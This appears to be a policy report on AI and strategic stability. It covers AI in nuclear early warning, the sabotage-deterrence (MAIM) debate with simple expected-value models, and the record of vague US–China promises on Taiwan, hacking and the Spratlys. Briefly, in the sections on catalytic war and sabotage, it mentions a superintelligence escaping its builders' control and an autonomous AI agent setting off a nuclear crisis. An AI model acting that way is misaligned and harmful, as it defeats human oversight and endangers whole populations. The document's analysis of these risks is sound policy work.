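A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and a leader may have only a few minutes to respond to a warning. AI could give leaders more time by analysing sensor data faster. But if the other side's software can choose targets and order conventional strikes within minutes, leaders have less time to tell whether an attack on a radar is the start of a nuclear war. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems already raise the risk of nuclear war by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis.

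A more accurate warning system is not always safer. In Kent and Thaler's framework, a leader whose forces are very vulnerable might gain by firing once the probability of an enemy attack passed 23 percent. Suppose that on any day of a crisis the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000, and the warning system detects every real attack but gives a false alarm one day in 1,000. Only about 9 percent of alarms are then real, so the leader waits. If AI cuts false alarms to one day in 10,000, half of all alarms are real, and the same leader fires even when the alarm is false.

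In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of an American missile attack was false, partly because he did not trust a new system. A machine with a better record would have been harder to doubt. Erin Dumbacher, who retold the case in *Foreign Affairs*, wants people to keep control of early warning as well as launch. She argues that language models invent facts and that a convincing fake video would need to mislead a president for only a few minutes. Biden and Xi's promise in Lima covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the software used to warn leaders of an attack.

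An enemy could also attack the AI itself. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British government, examined five scenarios and found that ordinary malfunctions would be hard to distinguish from sabotage. A government whose warning software failed during a crisis would have to decide quickly whether the cause was a malfunction or an attack. If conventional and nuclear forces share command networks, an attack meant for one could hit the other. Panda (2026) suggests in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* that an AI agent acting on its own could set off a crisis between nuclear powers, as strategists once feared a small ally might.

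Some governments may be tempted to let a machine launch the weapons too. In an experiment described in Fakti.bg's *Armageddon on Autopilot*, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz gave British members of parliament and the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear strikes on any country that comes to its aid. Participants found the threat more convincing, and were more willing to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. Because any one nuclear power might gain by automating alone, the nuclear powers have a reason to limit automation together. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), agreement is more likely where AI and nuclear weapons meet than elsewhere in either field.

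### Deterrence by sabotage

The most discussed attempt to extend deterrence to the AI race is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They use "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense, not the Trump administration's. They fear that the first state to have it could invent weapons so quickly that rivals would be helpless, and that this might even undermine nuclear deterrence. They are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next.

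Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that no great power would let a rival use AI to make a bid for dominance. Other states would first spy on the project and secretly interfere with it. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks and finally fire missiles at the data centres. The fear of losing the project would deter a state from making the bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War name for mutual vulnerability. To keep it stable, they want states to spell out the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary service.

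| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Satellites can count silos, and sensors can see a launch | Satellites can see a data centre, but not what its computers are doing |
| Threshold | The launch or explosion of a nuclear weapon | An AI project that looks too powerful, such as fully automated AI research |
| Assured retaliation | Hidden weapons survive an attack and reach their targets | No guarantee that sabotage works, and the victim may recover |
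| Symmetry | Each side can destroy the other's society | The leader in AI has more to lose from sabotage, and the follower has more to fear from the race |

The two kinds of deterrence also differ in timing. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while sabotage stops a project before anyone has used it to do harm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who carried it out. But MAIM requires each side's AI projects to stay easy to destroy, so the temptation to strike first, which Schelling wanted to remove, remains and has to be managed.

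*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability would require both sides to have enough visibility into each other's AI work and enough ability to sabotage it. American laboratories are easier to spy on than Chinese ones, but China's leading firms publish many of their models. It is unclear how far Beijing shares the fear behind the theory. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst who contributed to the same volume as Fearon, suggests that Chinese leaders might prefer to let the Americans get there first and copy the results, in which case sabotage would work against their interests.

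Chinese arguments about stability mostly concern interference milder than sabotage. When Shen Yi compared technology blockades to missile defences, he was in effect accusing Washington of already holding back a rival's progress. An American official might see chip controls as a peaceful alternative to sabotage, but in Shen's view they are already a step towards conflict.

### When would sabotage be worth it?

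Suppose a state believes that its rival will gain a decisive lead with probability *p*. Let *L* be the loss it would suffer if that happened, and *C* the cost of sabotaging the project, including any retaliation. If sabotage always works, the state gains by it when

*p* × *L* > *C*

With *L* = 100 and *C* = 20, the threshold is *p* = 0.2. A state that estimates *p* at 0.15 expects to lose 15 by leaving the project alone and 20 by attacking it, so it does nothing. At 0.25, it attacks. One new intelligence report could move the estimate that far, even if the rival has done nothing different. *C* could itself be an expected loss, such as a one-in-ten chance of losing 200 in a war.

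Suppose the rival has built an enormous data centre. It may be serving a chatbot, in which case *p* is 0, or running automated AI research, in which case *p* is 0.5. If the two look equally likely, the average *p* is 0.25 and the state attacks, so half the time it destroys a data centre that was only serving a chatbot. If inspectors could tell the state which was true, it would attack only a research project, and its average cost would fall from 20 to 10.

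Waiting for better information can have the same benefit. If the state will learn the truth next year and can still attack for 20, waiting also costs 10 on average. But if the rival is moving its computers underground and an attack next year would cost 60, the state won't attack then even if the news is bad, because its expected loss from not attacking is only 50. Waiting now costs 25 on average and attacking today costs 20, so the rival's effort to protect itself leads the state to attack sooner.

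### The critics and the replies

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that a state could estimate *p* well enough. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips, compute and data centres are poor guides to progress, which can also come from better algorithms. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised officials in Washington in January 2025 because it had needed far fewer resources than American models. A state could mistake a national cloud service for a bid for dominance, or miss a real one. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack and tries to strike first, as in Schelling's burglar problem.

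Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that their transparency proposals would improve visibility. They also expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, long enough for a rival to notice. They are right that the pressure to attack comes from the race and would exist without their theory. But they also expect and hope that governments will become more accepting of sabotage. In the model, that would lower *C* and make an attack more tempting for a state, whether its intelligence about its rival is good or bad.

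Researchers also disagree about red lines. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. David Abecassis, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, calls the thresholds unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a usable line, and that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring retaliation, and no rival has taken the grid down. But attacks on power grids are rare, while companies develop AI every day. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, so the move to full automation may have no obvious starting point.

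Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the threat is credible. Companies can rebuild data centres or move their work elsewhere, and the United States could respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons under its 2018 policy. If *C* includes a large enough risk of nuclear war, it exceeds *L*, and no value of *p* justifies an attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and think leaders might take that risk again if an intelligence recursion were plainly under way.

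Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argue that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Mild interference would show the rival how seriously others took its project and force it to spend money on protection. But a rival that protects its project invites an early attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to secret sabotage and cyberattack, deterrence would rest on missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

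### What an agreement would have to change

An agreement could reduce *p* itself, for example by banning fully automated AI research, or it could narrow the uncertainty about *p*. In the data-centre example, reliable inspection halves the number of attacks without limiting anyone's AI. Sarah Kreps, in the volume with Fearon's chapter, thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before very powerful AI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed makes companies and governments careless about safety. A pause without inspection would reduce the pressure to rush, but it could backfire because it would also prolong the uncertainty.

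Reducing *L* might be easier. If each side were sure that its nuclear weapons would survive anything the other invented, falling behind in AI would mean losing influence and income, but not being conquered. Lowering *L* from 100 to 40 raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5. Fearon's argument implies that leaders already have good reason to use the lower figure. Mueller answers that they will act on their beliefs, correct or not. Promises not to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems, and restraint on missile defence, might therefore do more for stability in AI than they appear to.

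Several analysts would rather make sabotage less rewarding than threaten it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to absorb an attack, much as nuclear deterrence relied on second-strike forces that could survive one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and assurance. If an attack has only a 50 percent chance of working, the threshold for attacking doubles to 0.4. But each side would have to build this resilience before the other feared a breakthrough, or the work itself would give the other a reason to attack early.

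An agreement that only raised *C*, such as a promise of severe retaliation for any attack on a data centre, would reduce sabotage but also protect a state that was racing recklessly. That matters because a superintelligence could escape its builder's control. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that this would be no better for China than American domination. It would be a disaster for the United States too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the harm from losing control in a model of two states choosing to race or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues instead that states will keep racing even if catastrophe is likely, because they consider certain defeat worse.

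The two arguments differ mainly over how leaders rank losing control of AI against losing to a rival. In public, Trump has treated losing to a rival as the greater danger. He has said that whoever wins AI wins, and in September he refused to open up the American lead. For now, that refusal rules out the inspection that would help most in the data-centre example.

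## How have vague promises between the two governments fared before?

For half a century, vague promises have helped the United States and China deal with each other without settling their main disputes, but they have done much less to change what either government does. The closest test is a September 2015 pledge by both governments not to hack companies for commercial gain. Chinese break-ins at Western firms fell to a low level and stayed there for a few years. But the decline had begun more than a year before the pledge, and by the end of 2018 Washington was accusing Beijing of breaking the pledge.

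### Why negotiators choose vague words

Trump and Xi's "strategic stability" formula is an example of constructive ambiguity. The Center for Israel Education's *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking* explains that this technique lets each side sign a text and keep its original position. Brookings' *When Ambiguity Is Destructive* credits Henry Kissinger, the American national security adviser and later secretary of state, with first using it in the 1970s, though diplomats had done much the same before him. In 1967 the UN Security Council unanimously passed a resolution calling for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war. The French text has *des territoires*, which can mean "from *the* territories", and so from all of them. Governments have argued about the missing "the" in the English text ever since.

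Governments have good reasons to make vague promises. Two governments may agree on nine points and be stuck on the tenth, and wording the tenth vaguely saves the other nine. Each leader can also describe the result at home in terms his own side will tolerate. Mikhail Troitskiy, a political analyst in Moscow quoted in RealClearWorld's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* (2018), thinks ambiguity can be "a force for common good if practiced consensually". He means that all sides know the deal is somewhat vague and accept this to end the talks well and keep their conflict from escalating. They also have to consider how much uncertainty their successors and voters will tolerate.

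The case against vague promises comes mostly from the Middle East. Brookings argues that constructive ambiguity prolonged the Oslo peace process between Israel and the Palestinians for more than twenty years and eventually doomed it. The accords of the 1990s left borders, Jerusalem, refugees and Israeli settlements for later. Each side could assume that the final deal would match its own reading, so each saw the other's conduct in the meantime as bad faith.

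Postponing a dispute helps if the dispute gets no harder to resolve with time, but does harm if one side uses the delay to settle the matter by its own actions.

### The Taiwan communiqués

In 1972 the Communist government in Beijing and the Nationalist government in Taipei both claimed to rule all of China, including Taiwan. The United States recognised Taipei and had a treaty to defend it, but President Richard Nixon wanted better relations with Beijing. In the communiqué that ended his visit to China, the United States said that it "acknowledges that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain" that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. It also said that it did not challenge that position. This acknowledgement described only what other people believed. Both Chinese governments did hold that view, but nobody had asked the people of Taiwan.

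The English text of the second communiqué, which established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979, says the United States "recognizes" the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China and "acknowledges the Chinese position" that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses the same verb in both places, *chengren* (承认), which can mean "admit" or "acknowledge" but is also the ordinary word for recognising a government. A Chinese reader who sees it twice in a short document will naturally read it the same way both times. The Chinese text of the 1972 communiqué had used a weaker expression, *renshi dao* (认识到), roughly "is aware". When American senators asked about the difference in February 1979, Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher said the United States regarded the English text as binding and "acknowledge" as the word that counted. This year's pairing of "reciprocity"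 with *duideng* is similar.

Congress then complicated matters with the Taiwan Relations Act of April 1979, which commits the United States to provide Taiwan with the weapons it needs to defend itself. American presidents have since cited the communiqués and the act together, as Barack Obama did beside Xi in the Rose Garden in 2015 (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Chinese officials cite only the communiqués, which Beijing considers the political foundation of the relationship (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

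When the United States and China normalized relations, they left the question of American arms sales to Taiwan unsettled, and Beijing wanted a date for their end. In China Business Intelligence's *Remembering August 1982 Communique*, an American who took part in the negotiations recalls that he could not see how the United States could legally "cease" the sales. In June 1982 a newspaper columnist published a phrase under which Washington would "gradually diminish and ultimately cease" them, and accused Secretary of State Alexander Haig of lying to President Ronald Reagan about the talks. Haig resigned later that month. On 15 August his successor, George Shultz, told Reagan that the negotiators had a text ready for the two governments to approve (Shultz 1982, *Taiwan Arms Issue*).

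The communiqué of 17 August 1982 no longer contained the word "cease". In the text quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan and Their Meaning Today*, the United States promises not to exceed the level of recent arms sales to Taiwan and "intends to reduce gradually" those sales, leading over time "to a final resolution". The text gives no date and does not specify what the resolution would be. Beijing could take it as the end of the sales, while Washington could take it as a peaceful settlement between Beijing and Taipei, after which Taiwan would need no American weapons. China described peaceful reunification as its "fundamental policy". That statement appears near the American one, but the text does not explicitly make either conditional on the other.

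On the same day, Reagan signed a private directive to Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that made American willingness to reduce arms sales "conditioned absolutely" on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution. The directive, which the Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, has analysed, also tied the quantity and quality of the arms entirely to the threat from China, so that Taiwan's defences would keep pace with Chinese forces. According to a cable from the same summer, published by the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy in Taipei, the United States would sell more arms if China became more hostile.

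Under the public communiqué, arms sales to Taiwan should shrink over the years however strong China's military becomes, but under Reagan's private memorandum, every new Chinese fighter or missile is a reason to sell Taiwan something. For about a decade the two were compatible, because Chinese forces modernised slowly. Washington trimmed its sales a little each year, while American companies helped Taiwan develop its own fighter, which the word "sales" arguably did not cover. Then China bought advanced Su-27 fighters from Russia, and in September 1992 George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16s to Taiwan. Beijing called this a breach, and it is hard to disagree given the communiqué's plain words, although Reagan's rule made the sale nearly compulsory.

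The Trump administration declassified the memorandum on 30 August 2019 to stress the link between arms sales and Chinese behaviour. A spokesman for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, quoted by China Daily, called it "totally wrong and invalid". He had a point about its authority, since one party cannot add a condition to an agreed text through a secret internal memorandum. But the United States had insisted on including China's peaceful policy in the communiqué, which it would have had little reason to do if the policy had no bearing on the sales.

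The ambiguity in the communiqués let both governments stop arguing about sovereignty long enough to do other business. They opened embassies, cooperated against the Soviet Union and built an enormous trade, while Taiwan kept governing itself and became a democracy. It is harder to say how much the wording did for peace. For most of the period China had too few ships and aircraft to invade, and the US Navy was near, so there might have been no war under any wording. The argument about arms sales to Taiwan never stopped, and in 2024 it ended the nuclear talks.

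### The promise not to aim missiles

On 27 June 1998, in Beijing, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would not target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Unlike the communiqués, the promise was clear, but neither side could tell whether the other had kept it.

Aiming a modern missile means loading coordinates into its guidance computer. In peacetime, an American missile could be set to coordinates in the open ocean, so that an accidental launch would end in the sea. Its wartime target stayed on file, and Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, estimated that a crew could restore it by computer in about ten seconds before firing. Satellites cannot detect which coordinates a missile holds, and an inspector who checked them could not rule out a change later the same day.

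The value of China's promise was even harder to judge. Weeks before the summit, the Washington Times reported a CIA assessment that 13 of China's 18 longest-range missiles were aimed at American cities. But China kept those missiles without fuel or warheads, and crews needed hours to prepare one. An accidental launch was therefore already very unlikely, and crews preparing a deliberate one would have had plenty of time to enter a target.

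The 1998 detargeting promise had little military value, though it meant that an American missile fired by mistake would probably have missed China. Its political value was greater at the time. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons the month before, and Clinton and Jiang wanted to look like responsible nuclear powers. Clinton was also under attack at home over American satellite technology that had reached China, and he needed a result to bring back. Beijing had wanted the United States to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but settled for detargeting. Within a year, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but most Chinese people did not accept that, and the promise did not help in the crisis that followed.

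Neither government has ever accused the other of breaking their promise not to target nuclear weapons at each other. That is a poor sign of compliance, since neither would have evidence of a violation, but it has made the promise easy to repeat. The five nuclear powers did so in January 2022, when they declared that none of their weapons were targeted at one another or at any other state.

### What the 2015 cyber pledge covered

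For years American officials had accused China of hacking Western companies and passing the stolen information to Chinese competitors. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama gave himself the power to impose sanctions on hackers and those who profit from them, and by August the press reported that his administration had begun preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi arrived in Washington in late September.

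The White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) records the pledge that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and confidential business data, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The two sides also promised to answer each other's requests for help with hacking cases and to hold a dialogue twice a year, with a hotline for disputes.

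The last phrase of the pledge exempted a wide array of espionage, according to The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* (2018), because American agencies also spy on foreign companies, for instance to learn about weapons or sanctions-busting, and Washington did not want to stop. The pledge also did not cover the kind of theft the United States had discovered in the months before the summit, when hackers took the personnel records of about 22 million people from a government office. American officials blamed China, but James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, admitted that his own agencies would not have hesitated for a minute to do the same if they had had the chance.

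The Obama-Xi pledge also did not define the boundary between commercial theft and ordinary espionage, as Burke (2021) points out in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm Against Commercial IP Theft*. Suppose Chinese hackers copy navigation software from an American aerospace firm. The theft is ordinary espionage if the software goes to the air force, but it breaks the pledge if the software goes to a company that builds airliners. In China, one state-owned group may build both military aircraft and airliners. To prove a violation, an accuser has to show that the hackers worked for the government or with its knowledge, and what the government wanted the data for.

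Xi gave a shorter version in the Rose Garden. He said, through an interpreter, that neither government would engage in or knowingly support "online theft of intellectual properties", and did not mention commercial advantage. Taken literally, that would forbid much of what both countries' spies do, so he was probably abbreviating.

Observers disagreed at once about whether Xi had conceded anything. The Diplomat's *China-US Cyber Agreements* (2015) argued that he had only put his own authority behind Beijing's long-standing claim that it did not collect commercial intelligence. Burke considered it a breakthrough, because no Chinese leader had previously accepted the American distinction between the two kinds of hacking. Both views can be true, since Xi admitted nothing about the past but accepted a standard that others could hold him to. In November 2015 the G20 leaders adopted almost the same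 sentence, which Burke thinks they would not have done without the bilateral text.

### How far the hacking fell, and when

The best public evidence comes from FireEye, an American security company that other companies hired to find intruders in their networks. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) identified 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations, by 72 groups that the firm believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. FireEye found more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The number of active groups fell from 60 or 70 in 2013 to 13 in the months after the pledge. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

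Much of the decline in Chinese espionage came before the pledge. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's visit. The firm saw another drop just before he came, which it thought China might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* counts more than 60 economic espionage operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen before the pledge, and a "relative handful" afterwards. If a handful means five, roughly two thirds of the fall came before the pledge. The article concludes that the pledge "locked in a trend".

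A security firm counts only the intrusions it detects, mostly on its own customers' networks, so hackers who had become more careful would look as if they had stopped. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller in volume but more focused and calculated. American intelligence agencies had other sources, however, and reached a similar view. In May 2017 testimony posted by the Federation of American Scientists (2017), they cited private experts who still saw Chinese activity, but "at volumes significantly lower" than before September 2015. Better hiding alone probably can't explain a drop that large.

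### Pressure, reform or the promise?

FireEye named Xi's military and political reforms, the public exposure of Chinese hacking, and pressure from the American government as causes, but did not rank them. Their dates give some evidence of which mattered more.

Exposure came first, in February 2013, when Mandiant, later a FireEye subsidiary, traced years of corporate theft to a particular unit of the Chinese army. Intrusions were still above 70 a month fourteen months later, so exposure alone did not stop much. Meanwhile, Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying, which began in spring 2013, had weakened Washington's position. The indictments of May 2014 fit the start of the decline much better, though one coincidence in timing proves little.

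The 2015 sanctions threat came too late to explain why Chinese economic cyber espionage began to fall. It probably explains why Xi agreed to the pledge, and perhaps the last part of the fall. Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, listed the threat among the causes of the fall in NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*.

Xi also had his own reasons for making the pledge. From 2013 he was cracking down on officials and officers who used state resources for private ends, including hacking companies on the side. At the end of 2015 he put the army's hackers under a new central command. If he wanted fewer freelance operations and better hidden ones, he gave up little by promising to end the freelance kind. Burke reports the view that Xi endorsed the pledge because it helped with this clean-up, and that he never meant to keep it for long.

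These explanations are more compatible than they seem. A threat of sanctions may have produced the promise, which then gave Obama a reason to hold the sanctions back and Xi a reason to rein in his services, as he already wanted to do. On that reading, the words mattered because they set the terms of a bargain, which lasted as long as both sides had something to lose by ending it.

### Did China break the pledge?

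In July 2018, three American assessments differed on whether China was keeping its pledge on economic cyber-espionage. James Lewis, a cyber policy specialist at the think tank CSIS, told Mitchell (2018), in *CSIS' Lewis*, that "most people think it's holding", though he feared the trade war might end it. William Evanina, the top US counterintelligence official, said China was not honouring it, according to CyberScoop's *Economic cyber-espionage is here to stay, U.S. counterintelligence report says*. His own office's report was milder, finding that Chinese activity had continued but at lower volumes than before the pledge, according to Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said About Chinese Economic Espionage*.

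Most of the difference came from what each of them counted. According to Defense One (2018), the report found that most detected Chinese operations against American private industry targeted defence contractors with security clearances, or IT and communications firms. An attack on a company that builds missiles is theft from private industry, but it is also the kind of spying that the pledge allowed. Three months earlier, CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) had found fairly limited evidence of obvious violations, going by the technicalities. It suggested that the word "knowingly" might even have encouraged Beijing to distance itself from its hackers so that it could deny knowing what they did.

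The United States formally accused China of breaking its promise in December 2018, when it charged hackers whom the Justice Department linked to China's Ministry of State Security. In the Justice Department's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein quoted the phrase about competitive advantages and said the alleged activity violated it. China denied the accusation, as it has denied every such charge. In May 2024 the US trade representative's office found that China had become "more aggressive" in acquiring foreign technology, particularly through hacking. According to The Strategist's *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise*, publicly recorded cases of such theft across all states dipped temporarily after the G20 text of 2015, then tripled between 2017 and 2022. Some of that rise may reflect better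 detection.

Burke gives two more reasons why the pledge eroded. Xi may have seen it as a personal understanding with Obama that lapsed when Trump took office. The Trump administration also began to treat economic security as part of national security, which blurred the line between commercial and security espionage on which the pledge depended. If industrial strength is a security matter, stealing industrial secrets can count as security espionage. Chinese officials now complain that Washington defines "national security" too broadly, but in 2015 the same broad definition would have helped Chinese hackers justify stealing trade secrets.

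The pledge probably helped limit hacking for two or three years, when Xi also had his own reasons to limit it.

### The Spratly Islands statement

At the same news conference in 2015, Xi said of the Spratly Islands, where China was turning reefs into islands, that "China does not intend to pursue militarization". China calls the Spratlys the Nansha, and several of its neighbours also claim them. The statement surprised many American officials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, which called its meaning unclear. The officials immediately tried to build on the statement, although it does not appear in the White House fact sheet.

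China went on building, adding runways about three kilometres long and fighter hangars on three of the reefs, Fiery Cross, Subi and Mischief. By the end of 2016 commercial satellite pictures showed anti-aircraft guns, and in May 2018 American media reported anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on all three. The United States withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise that month. In June Defense Secretary Jim Mattis said the weapons directly contradicted Xi's promise in the Rose Garden.

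Beijing denied any contradiction. It held that the islands are Chinese territory, that any country may defend its own territory, and that it is the US Navy that militarises the area, by sailing warships past them. The defence argument predated Xi's statement. In April 2015, five months earlier, a foreign ministry spokeswoman had said publicly that the new islands would serve "necessary" military defence as well as civilian purposes. An American official who knew this had reason to ask Xi's team what "militarization" meant. Xi's words were also about intentions, which a government can change without having lied.

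Still, few listeners in the Rose Garden could have expected missile batteries, and Xi must have known how the sentence would sound. Troitskiy's condition, that both sides know a deal is vague and accept it, was not met, because the Americans took Xi's remark about the Spratlys for a promise. The Taiwan negotiators, by contrast, had argued over every verb and knew what they were leaving open.

This case also shows that being able to check is not enough. Anyone could buy pictures of the runways, but the pictures could not settle whether a violation had occurred, because the two governments had never agreed on what would count as one. The cyber pledge was worded fairly exactly, but compliance was hard to check because the relevant facts were hidden inside Chinese ministries and companies.

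| Promise | Wording | Could the other side check? | What happened | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's status, 1979 | The US "acknowledges the Chinese position"; *chengren* in Chinese | Nothing to check, since it states a position | Diplomatic relations; Taiwan still governs itself | Whether the US accepted that Taiwan is part of China |
| Arms for Taiwan, 1982 | The US "intends to reduce gradually" its sales | Yes, for announced sales | Small cuts, then 150 F-16s in 1992 and many later sales | Whether the cuts depended on China's peaceful policy |
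| Detargeting, 1998 | Neither side targets its strategic nuclear weapons at the other | No | Unknown | Nothing in public |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | No theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" | Partly: break-ins leave traces, but purpose and state knowledge are hard to prove | A fall from mid-2014, a few quiet years, US accusations of violation from 2018 | Whether China broke it, and where commercial theft ends |
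| Spratly Islands, 2015 | China "does not intend to pursue militarization" | Yes, by satellite | Runways, hangars and missiles by 2018 | Whether defending one's own claimed territory is militarisation |

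## What would a promise of human control over military AI bind each side to?

So far, a promise of human control commits the United States and China to very little that they were not already doing. In Lima in 2024, the two governments ruled out letting a machine alone decide to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026, if Beijing ever accepts the American account of it, would also rule out large attacks in which no person takes part. Neither would stop an officer from approving one strike after another on a computer's advice, spending only a few seconds on each. The Shenzhen understanding is also vaguer than the 2015 cyber pledge and harder to check than Xi's remark about the Spratlys.

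### The wording of Lima and Shenzhen

Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In China's readout, reprinted in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), they "stressed" the same need. The American text adds that both leaders wanted to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". China's readout omits this, but a foreign ministry spokesperson included it the next day in a longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024).

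Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before. He did not think either was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI. He called the idea "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

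The Shenzhen understanding has no text to compare. According to The Straits Times, Bessent described it in three ways in a single television interview: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Reuters used broader wording, military decisions that *use* AI, which could include an officer reading a machine-translated message. Bloomberg, in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, wrote only of autonomous major actions.

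Xi's sentence about keeping AI under human control covers the whole technology. He had said at the White House in September that "the development of AI" should always be under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). That could apply to a chatbot or a power grid as much as to a missile. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin published in Shenzhen does not mention AI.

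### One strike, approved in seconds

Suppose an AI system combines drone video, radar and radio intercepts, marks a building as an enemy command post and proposes a missile strike. An officer looks at the screen for five seconds and presses "approve". Whether he has kept a promise of human control depends on terms that neither government has defined for this purpose.

An attack involves many decisions, including where to look, which signals to trust, what the building is, which weapon to use and when to fire. The software has made most of them by the time the officer sees the proposal. The Lima commitment covers only the decision whether to use nuclear weapons, so it does not apply to this strike unless the missile is nuclear.

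Even for nuclear weapons, the Lima statement is narrower than what the United States had already committed to. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons or stop using them. "Informing" covers the warning and analysis that reach the president, and "executing" covers the steps after the order. The Lima statement includes neither, and it leaves some room for automatic retaliation. In the 1980s Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders after an attack had destroyed the leadership, though a small crew in a bunker still took the last step. A leader who switched on a version without the crew could argue that a human had made the decision in advance.

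Bessent's phrase "decisions that SI makes" is odd for a different reason, because it treats the software as the decision-maker and then adds a person.

**Involved** is the weakest of the four words. The officer who pressed the button was involved. So was the general who switched the system on that morning, and perhaps the engineer who wrote the list of permitted targets. If any one of them is enough, almost every weapon meets the requirement.

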